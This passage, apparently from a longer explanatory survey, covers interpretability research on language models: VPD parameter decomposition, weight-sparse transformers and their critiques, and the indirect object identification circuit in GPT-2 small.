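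A matrix can be written as a sum like this in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. VPD searches for a sum in which each token needs only a few pieces and removing the others leaves the model's predictions unchanged. It trains a second transformer that takes the model's activations and gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. This second transformer is wider than the model being studied (2,048 numbers against 768) and no easier to interpret, but researchers can check its scores by removing the pieces rated unnecessary and seeing whether the predictions change.

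### Removing pieces at random and on purpose

Each piece can be multiplied by any number from its importance up to 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, and one with an importance of 0 can take any multiplier from 0 to 1. The predictions should stay the same for every choice of multipliers, which is a much stricter requirement than keeping them the same when all the unneeded pieces are removed together.

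For example, suppose two pieces write +3 and −3 along the same direction on some token. Removing both changes nothing, so a laxer test could classify both as unneeded. Removing only one shifts the output by 3, so VPD's rule counts both as needed.

Without this rule, one could "decompose" any model by inventing a separate piece for every training example. Each piece would produce the right output on its own example and count as unneeded on all the others. The result would be a lookup table of the training data, unrelated to how the model works. This decomposition fails under VPD's rule because some of the other examples' pieces will be switched on at the same time and spoil the output.

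There are too many combinations of multipliers to test them all, so VPD chooses some at random and others with an adversary, a search procedure that adjusts the multipliers step by step to do as much damage as possible. Errors that mostly cancel under random multipliers can all add up under the adversary, like the omitted terms that weaken a compact proof.

VPD is the third method in a series. Lee Sharkey, who works on all three, explained the original idea in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025). The parts must add up to the network's weights, each input must use as few of them as possible, and each part must be simple. Without the last condition, one could call the whole network a single part. In the original method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), every part was as large as the whole network, which took too much memory for anything but toy models.

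*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD, 2025) used rank-one pieces instead and tested them with random multipliers. The experiments were still on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to small transformers and recovered the two-step copying circuit of an induction head. VPD added the adversary and a penalty on pieces that the model uses often.

This penalty is meant to break up pieces that do two unrelated jobs. For each piece, it is roughly the number of tokens that need the piece, multiplied by the logarithm of that number. A piece needed on 500 of 1,000 tokens adds 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,480. Two pieces needed on 250 tokens each add about 3,990 in total, so the penalty pushes VPD to split the piece if it can.

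### What came out of the 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD up to 38,912 pieces, and it used about 10,000. A token needs 205 of them on average, or about 2%. Those 205 contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, compared with 28 million in the full matrices.

The number of pieces VPD uses seems to depend on the model rather than the settings. When the researchers halved, doubled and quadrupled the number available, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Transcoders allowed more features used nearly all of them, partly by splitting one broad feature into several narrower ones.

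The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on. The last column gives the point in the original training run at which the model predicted text equally well.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
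| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the needed pieces, the model is as good as it was 12% of the way through training. Measured against an ablated loss of 10.8, the same result would count as 97% "loss recovered". *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* had suggested measuring in training compute instead, because such scores can mislead.

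Few other papers report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. When it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the model performed as well as one trained with 10% of the compute. VPD gets a similar figure for all four layers of its model, but GPT-4 is so much larger that the comparison doesn't mean much.

The adversary does far more damage than random removal. The researchers measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. They tested the finished decomposition with a longer search than the one used in training:

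| Steps in the adversary's search | KL divergence from the original predictions (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the model scores worse than the 10.8 it would get by guessing evenly over the whole vocabulary, so it is confidently wrong. The adversary caused this by changing only the parts of the pieces that were supposed to be unnecessary.

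Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue against requiring perfect robustness. In a model with superposition, most pieces respond faintly to unrelated inputs. This noise normally cancels out, but an adversary can make it add up, so a test that required perfect robustness could reject a good decomposition. They don't know how much robustness is enough. The answer matters for explaining the whole model because they plan to explain individual predictions and then merge the explanations, which works only if the pieces behind one prediction don't disturb another.

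### Are the pieces better than transcoders?

Transcoders, which researchers have also applied to GPT-2 small, are the main alternative to VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues tested both methods by replacing all four MLPs at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, however the team counted the parts.

The comparison was somewhat unfair, though, because VPD trains on the model's final predictions and transcoders normally train on each MLP's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on final predictions too, VPD no longer performed better. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

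VPD was still more reliable. The researchers tested the replacement MLPs on the original model's activations and on activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in both cases. Transcoders trained on the original activations did well on those but raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 nats on the others, and transcoders trained on the activations with errors showed the reverse pattern. The transcoders had apparently learned to correct for particular errors rather than to imitate the MLPs, so a transcoder can score well while misrepresenting the computation.

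To test whether the pieces were interpretable, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. This should be easy if the piece has a clear theme. VPD's pieces did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Attention patterns that no single head owns

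Transcoders don't cover attention layers, so the results on attention are the more novel part of the work. VPD splits both the query matrix and the key matrix into pieces, so each attention score becomes a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece. In the model's second layer, VPD found 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which gives 720 pairs to examine in each head. That is far fewer than the 2.5 billion pairs of tokens, although each pair's effect also depends on the distance between the two positions.

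One pair, a query piece and a key piece, makes tokens attend to the tokens just before them. The query piece is important on 97% of tokens and the key piece on nearly all of them. Both have weights in several heads, and removing their interaction destroys the attention to recent tokens in every head that had it. Previously, a researcher would have labelled one head in this layer the "previous-token head" and missed the other heads involved. That head gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so the label doesn't fully describe it.

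The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Different heads use this pair to look back over different distances, perhaps to track whether a bracket or quotation is still open.

A third pattern involves phrases such as "it is" and "there are". A query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" matches key pieces that respond to an earlier "it" or "there". This can also make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether a larger model would do better. They write that they have "barely scratched the surface" of the attention computations in this model.

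### 150 pieces for one pronoun

For "The princess lost her crown", the model gives " her" a probability of 0.59 after " lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces that matter to this one prediction and found 150. Of the two pathways that stand out, one carries information about being female from " princess" to the next position through an attention layer, and the other detects the verb " lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

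Without the adversary, the smallest set that gave the right answer had six pieces, nearly all from those two pathways. Using only these six raised the probability of " her" to 0.90. Many published circuits rest on this kind of evidence, but here it is misleading. When the adversary could switch the remaining pieces partly on and off, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to raise the probability of " her", but the model uses many others to rule out different continuations.

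The 150 pieces are not a complete account either, since the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.44. The researchers don't try to explain all 150. They repeated the analysis for "The prince lost his crown", which needed 160 pieces, 95 of them the same and at the same positions. The six-piece circuit from the prince sentence predicts " his" even when given the princess sentence, which suggests the model treats male pronouns as the default.

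The overlap is encouraging, because understanding the model would be hopeless if each prediction needed 150 new pieces. Other researchers try to get smaller circuits by training models in which most weights are zero.

### Changing the model by hand

If we understand a part of the model, we should be able to change it on purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the write direction of one piece with the direction for the token "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, and mostly treats other colons as before.

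They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA was better than the edit, with fewer side effects near the emoticons and in other text. With only 10 examples, it still had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to it, so it is a favourable case. The edit still shows that a piece can do roughly what its label describes, which matters more here than whether editing beats training.

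A later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, gives similar evidence. Its author trained individual pieces of the same model and got better results after switching to the one piece whose label mentioned only German.

### Are these the model's real parts?

Goodfire argues in a plain-language summary that pieces which pass VPD's tests are real computational structure. But running VPD again with a different random seed gives noticeably different pieces, which is one reason to doubt this. The researchers matched each piece with its closest counterpart from another run and scored how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. The read and write directions each scored about 0.5 on average, and whole pieces scored 0.28. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81.

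Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that one network may have many equally good decompositions, which would fit what Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks. Because the decomposition changes with the seed, it is harder to claim that these particular 10,000 pieces are *the* mechanisms of the model. It would help to know whether different runs lead to the same explanations of the model's behaviour, even if they use different pieces.

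The pieces may also be too small to be mechanisms, because each belongs to a single matrix and a mechanism usually involves several. The paper includes a method for grouping pieces that the model needs at the same time, but the researchers hardly used it. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares several ways of grouping them. On a toy network whose mechanisms were known, grouping pieces that are active together worked better than using a measure based on the pieces' effects on the output, which Mayner had predicted would work best.

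Any such grouping has trouble with parts that the model always uses. In the discussion of the LessWrong post announcing VPD, one participant conceded that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. Both follow-up projects used Goodfire's model and decomposition, so neither is an independent replication.

### From a list of parts to an explanation

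VPD has divided the model's layers into pieces, but nobody has explained most of them. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled 10,000 pieces in about eight words each, using up to 30 examples per piece. Some labels are wrong or incomplete. For example, they omit that two of the query pieces respond mainly to the start of a text. Even a correct label usually describes when a piece is important, not what it contributes or why it is needed there.

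The harder problem is that pieces of an MLP's input matrix add up inside the neurons before GELU acts on the total, so the effect of one piece depends on which others are active. This same problem ended the direct reading of attention-only models. Bushnaq and colleagues summarise the interaction between each pair of pieces with a single number, which is valid only for the prompt in question. They stress that their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another but not what function connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from a diagram alone. Early results suggest the interactions are simpler than they might have been.

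The decomposition also leaves out the embedding matrix, which holds about 39 million of the 67 million parameters. The matrix is a lookup table, so this gap is smaller than the parameter count suggests, but a full account would still have to cover how the rest of the model uses its entries.

Nobody could yet use the 10,000 pieces to write the program that Bushnaq asked for. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate tracing and explaining the pieces, and to apply VPD to larger models. They have also decomposed a two-layer model trained on the SimpleStories dataset and found that its pieces and circuits were cleaner. That model can't do much besides tell stories, but it is probably the better model for attempting a hand-written program.

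## Can a language model be trained so that its workings are easier to read?

Researchers can train a model whose parts are less tangled from the start, whereas parameter decomposition tries to separate the parts of a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with nearly all weights held at zero. They traced a few of these models' simple skills to individual weights. But most of each model is still unexplained, and the models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

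### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads all the numbers in the residual stream, so the model can spread a feature across hundreds of them and still use it easily. If each neuron can read only a few numbers, a spread-out feature becomes hard to use, so training favours features concentrated in a few numbers.

Gao and colleagues made most of a model's weights zero by adding one operation after each training step. In every weight matrix, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. If a matrix may keep two of its six weights, and a step produces 0.9, −0.1, 0.3, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, only 0.9 and −0.7 stay. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the next step updates all the weights before the smallest are removed. Training starts with no limit on the number of nonzero weights, and the limit is then lowered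 over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The models resemble GPT-2 but are trained only on Python code generated by other language models, and have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. They also contain one dense part, a table that scores all 4.2 million pairs of current and next tokens. It does the same job as the first of Elhage's lookup tables, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens usually follow each other.

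### Cutting out a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one task, it has to continue a loop with "in" if the loop starts with "for", and with a colon if it starts with "while". For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it.

They defined the parts of a circuit much more finely than most earlier work, which usually treats a whole attention head as one part. A node is either a single neuron, a single number in a head's query, key or value, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

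The search gives each node a switch and trains the switches to keep the loss on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. A node that is off always outputs its average over the pretraining data. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Before measuring the loss, the researchers rescaled and shifted the pruned model's logits, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

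If the model can still do the task with everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit is sufficient for the task. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, the researchers ablated only the circuit, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted the pretraining data equally well.

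### How a model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. In the code `print("hi there`, the model should therefore predict `")` rather than `')`. The tokeniser treats the opening bracket and quote as one token. The circuit works as follows:

1. At the opening token, the embedding writes to one place in the residual stream for a double quote and another for a single quote.
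2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these. One, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of quote. The other, the quote classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so it looks for an opening quote from wherever it is, and copies the classifier's value to the current token.
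4. A positive value raises the logit of `")`, and a negative value raises the logit of `')`.

Here is the example with invented numbers, supposing that the detector gives the opening quote an attention score of 5 and every other token scores 0:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote classifier | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| `hi` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
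| `there` (current) | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The head outputs 0.98. If the model adds three times this to the logit of `")` and subtracts the same amount from the logit of `')`, the right answer's logit is 5.9 higher, which gives it a probability of 99.7%. With a single quote, the classifier is −1 and the same weights favour `')`.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think that with so few connections, someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also found that some of the nodes have the same meaning across all the training data and some don't.

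### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

Another task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to suggest a nested list.

Averaging is a flawed way to count brackets. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat. The full, unpruned model does make this error. The researchers could also make it misclassify a flat list as nested by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

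Successful predictions like these are stronger evidence than a high score after ablation, because they were tested on the complete model, with inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way, although other methods could also fail on long lists.

The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the string circuit. The six channels in its simplified description have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the description leaves out another 59 neurons and attention channels with 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

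They only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a string or a set, a Python type for unordered collections. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head finds that place and copies the type. Each of the three circuits took about a day of one researcher's work, and the team had picked these tasks because they looked simple.

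### The cost of sparsity

For a model of a given width, setting more of the weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-2 small has 124 million. The ICML 2026 version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* give the same limit.

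Zeros in a model's weights don't save computation on current hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix make these units hard to use. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on them and about 60 trillion on its other units. Training also has to compute an update for every weight, including those at zero, to decide which ones to keep. The researchers expect better software to narrow the gap, but they think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

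### Can pruning produce a misleading circuit?

A search for the smallest set of nodes that does a task might find a set that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this on sparse models trained on the SimpleStories dataset. The main result mostly held up, with smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones on two tasks and a weaker advantage on a third. But several experiments suggested that the models didn't use the circuits.

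One experiment used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a phrase about a male character and "when" after one about a female character. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

A second experiment used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In every sentence used for pruning, one name was male and the other female. A circuit can get these right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. That rule always fails when both names have the same gender, but the full model gets 81% of such sentences right, so it can't be relying on the rule. In 100 runs with different random seeds, pruning often found circuits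 that failed on nearly all same-gender sentences.

Pruned models can also exploit the normalisation step before the read-out. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation scales it back up, which amplifies the remaining nodes' contributions. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger.

These results don't directly overturn OpenAI's. Drori replaced nodes with zero rather than with their average value because this gave smaller circuits, and now suspects that averages would have been more faithful. But with averages, predicting "he" or "she" took about 100 nodes. The criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training, and it is weaker for the bracket circuit because predictions based on that circuit held in the unpruned model.

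OpenAI's circuits also don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues report that keeping a task working was much harder when they gave the supposedly irrelevant nodes random values from the training data instead of averages. Someone who works on parameter decomposition commented on Drori's post that pruning can exploit parts whose effects cancel out, and recommended random or adversarial removal, as in VPD.

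### What about the rest of the model?

The circuits cover a tiny share of each model. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that neurons and connections chosen at random are generally far less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

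In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to measure how much of the rest is readable. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLPs of four models, removed them one at a time, and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

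To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.0010, and keeping it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001. The rule then accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. They also tried the opposite, keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovered at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test requires good results across ten samples of new text:

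| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore makes the model as a whole more readable, not only the circuits researchers pick out. About a quarter of the weights with large effects have a reliable rule. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate input weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

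Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the test. Some of them may have a meaning that the rules can't express, such as "this passage is about a person", because the rules are based only on nearby tokens. But even the 15% that passed are not fully explained, because a rule describes when a weight matters and not what it does. The percentages, though not the ranking of the four models, depend heavily on which language model writes the rules.

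Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the zeros need no explanation, so the great majority of all the weights are interpretable. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the others have a rule, then 99.15% of the weights count as interpretable. That figure is correct, but it makes the model seem better understood than it is, because the zeros contribute nothing to what the model does.

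### Bridges to existing models

Training a readable new model doesn't explain an existing one. Gao's circuits use about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He compares them with a circuit of more than two dozen heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, for a task of roughly similar complexity. He concedes that the comparison is awkward, because his team built a new model and Wang's team interpreted an existing one. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he says that having to train new models is a downside, but he accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

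The proposed solution is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them before every attention step and every MLP. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half does the reverse. During training, the researchers run hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalise any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's. If this worked perfectly, the sparse model would go through the same stages as the dense one, in a form that people could read.

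Gao and colleagues tried it on a dense model with four layers. They found the part of the sparse model that records which kind of quote opened a string and changed its value from "double" to "single". They then sent the change through a bridge into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a signal that marks lines ending in a colon, such as those that begin with "while". The dense model's probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply than its probability of a single quote had in the first test.

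Both tests show that a readable signal in the sparse model has a counterpart in the dense one that affects its output. They don't show that the dense model computes the signal in the same way, or that bridges would work for a whole model. The researchers call the results preliminary. Since sparse models take so much compute, they suggest building bridges only for a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception.

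There is some evidence that sparse and dense models behave alike. They predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models that started from different random weights. Whether they also share circuits may depend on how one compares the circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to choose the next step in short logical proofs. When they listed each model's ten most important attention heads, the lists overlapped heavily. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply once they broke the ties at random. The connections between components overlapped little, in some cases hardly more than they would by chance.

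Weights can also be removed from a model after it has been trained, which takes less compute. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on networks that classify images and found that it didn't help. The circuits in the pruned networks were slightly larger than before. Sparsity seems to help only if the model can reorganise itself during training.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models to be easier to read, but only in their attention. They put an on/off gate on every link from one token to another in every head, then continued training GPT-2 small to use as few links as possible while keeping its loss within a set limit. The loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50, and only 0.22% of the links stayed on. At most positions, most heads now have no links left on. The same method left 0.44% of the links on in OLMo-7B,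 a model about 56 times larger. On the tasks they tested, the circuits had up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

So GPT-2 small doesn't need most of its links to predict text about as well as it does, at least for the 64-token passages in this experiment. But further training changed the weights, so an explanation of the new version may not apply to the original. The method also leaves the MLPs dense.

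### Other readable designs

Limiting the number of active neurons is another way to make a model more readable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories with 8,192 neurons per layer. At each token, only the eight most active neurons in each layer can pass on their output. A dense model needed 1,024 neurons per layer to predict the stories equally well.

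Even randomly chosen neurons in this model are readable. For each of 100 such neurons, a language model wrote a description and used it to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in the equally good dense model and 50% by chance. One neuron responds to text about loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

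Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits, with a median of 12 neurons, that reproduce single predictions. They found these circuits by zeroing all the other neurons, so Drori's doubts about zero ablation apply here too. The design doesn't simplify the attention heads or the weights between neurons.

A model whose real parts are known is also useful for testing other methods. Transcoders trained on one of its MLPs found directions with an average similarity of 0.71 to those of the real neurons, where 1 is a perfect match. Sparse autoencoders reached 0.47. Both methods therefore missed part of the true structure, even though the model should suit them well.

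Each neuron in a bilinear MLP multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, instead of applying GELU to one. If one sum detects "keep" and the other detects "in", the product is 1 only when both are present. The layer's output is a sum of products of two inputs, so a table with a weight for each pair of inputs describes it exactly, which is impossible with GELU. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention research on bilinear MLPs as part of a tradition of finding circuits directly in the weights. The tables stay simple only for a single layer, because two layers in a row can multiply four inputs and 12 layers can multiply 4,096.

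The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, a company that promotes AI that is interpretable by design. Adebayo (2024), the company's chief executive, describes the model in *Interpretable Intelligence*, a post updated in March 2026. He claims that it can break every prediction down into contributions from about 33,000 concepts that the company labelled in advance, 100,000 that the model learned in training, and a remainder. He also claims that the model performs about as well as models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data, and that suppressing certain concepts reduces harmful outputs from 80% to 29%.

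These are a vendor's claims about its own product. Even if they are all correct, they fall short of a full explanation. A list of contributions shows which concepts led to a prediction, but not how the network computed which concepts applied. The remainder can also contain anything the concepts miss.

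## Which parts of GPT-2 small have been explained?

Researchers have worked out roughly how GPT-2 small does a few narrow tasks, and what one of its 144 attention heads mainly does on ordinary text. Most of these results date from 2022 to 2024 and concern the model as OpenAI published it, not a version trained to be readable. Researchers tested these explanations on very different inputs, which matters because a head may do different jobs in different kinds of text.

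### Choosing between two names

The best-known account covers sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with common names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

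That figure overstates how well the model does the task, because it compares only the two names. On average, the model gives the right name a probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7%, presumably because the right name there also has to be more likely than every other token.

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Three of the groups do most of the work:

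1. Three duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. Four S-inhibition heads act at the final word, "to" (the S stands for the subject, John). They attend to the second "John" and copy the record to the current position, where it changes the queries of later heads so that these attend less to "John".
3. Three name-mover heads also act at "to". They attend to names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

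Suppose, as an invented example, that a name mover would give "Mary" and "John" equal attention scores and ignore all other tokens. If the S-inhibition heads lower John's score by 2, the attention weights become 88% for "Mary" and 12% for "John". If the name mover then raises each name's logit by 5 times its weight, " Mary" ends up 3.8 ahead, compared with an average lead of 3.56 in the real model.

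The other 16 heads support these groups or work against them. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads detect the repeated name in a second way. Eight backup name movers mostly take over the copying if researchers ablate the regular ones. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. For each head, they reran the sentence but replaced the head's output along one path with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped, the path mattered. They first found the name movers, then the heads that affect the name movers' queries, and so on.

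They also tested whether each head's label matches what it does. For example, they computed what a name mover would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The table gives the resulting logit difference, which is negative when the model prefers the wrong name:

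| Signal for the repeated name | Location correct | Location reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the location alone is enough to make the model choose " John". Reversing the name alone isn't.

### Is the list of heads complete?

The circuit's 87% score on the usual ablation test doesn't show that the list is complete. If a model had two separate mechanisms for the task, each good enough alone, a circuit containing only one of them would get a perfect score.

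Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared what was left. If the model still does the task and the reduced circuit doesn't, the model must be using something that the circuit lacks. The gap between the two was small when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for sets that maximized the gap, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

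Comparing a circuit's logit difference with the full model's, the usual test, isn't enough to judge the circuit. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers, among others, came within 0.1 of the full model, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit did much worse than the larger one when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups of heads, and the two did about equally badly in the adversarial search.

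The 26-head circuit accounts for how information about the names moves through the sentence, but not for what the MLPs contribute. In all the main experiments, the MLPs, LayerNorms and embeddings ran as usual. In a preliminary check, Wang and colleagues could ablate any single MLP except the first without much harm, but the model failed at the task when they ablated all the MLPs after the first. They also say they don't understand the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns.

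The best evidence for the account may be a prediction about the intact model. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something. The model then assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John, whose name was already repeated, the error rate fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. The account also doesn't cover why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" when her name is repeated.

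### What the location signal records

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the location signal depends on the word "and", rather than mostly on the distance between the two occurrences of "John", as Wang and colleagues had expected. Kissane's team trained an SAE on each layer's attention output and ablated the features one at a time. Three features in layer 5 mattered most (counting layers from zero, as most of this research does). All three respond to a repeated word, and differ in whether its first occurrence came before or after "and".

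They then tested this idea without the SAEs. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a different sentence. That sentence had other names, extra text at the beginning and more text between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference. When the only change was to replace "and" with "alongside", it kept 43%. With other replacements for "and", such as "with" or a comma, it kept between 29% and 68%.

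The S-inhibition heads therefore also work somewhat differently depending on the order of the names. In "Mary and John … John", the repeated name follows "and", and the signal in effect lowers attention to the name after "and". In "John and Mary … John", it in effect raises attention to the name after "and", which is closer to promoting Mary than to inhibiting John. Kissane and colleagues examined one route through these heads and found that eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in attention scores.

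*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) supports the division with a different method. It traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence and grouped similar circuits together. The circuits fell into two clean clusters, one for each order of the names, and the wording of the template made no clear difference. Many of the signals occurred in both clusters, so the 26-head circuit is partly an average over two related mechanisms.

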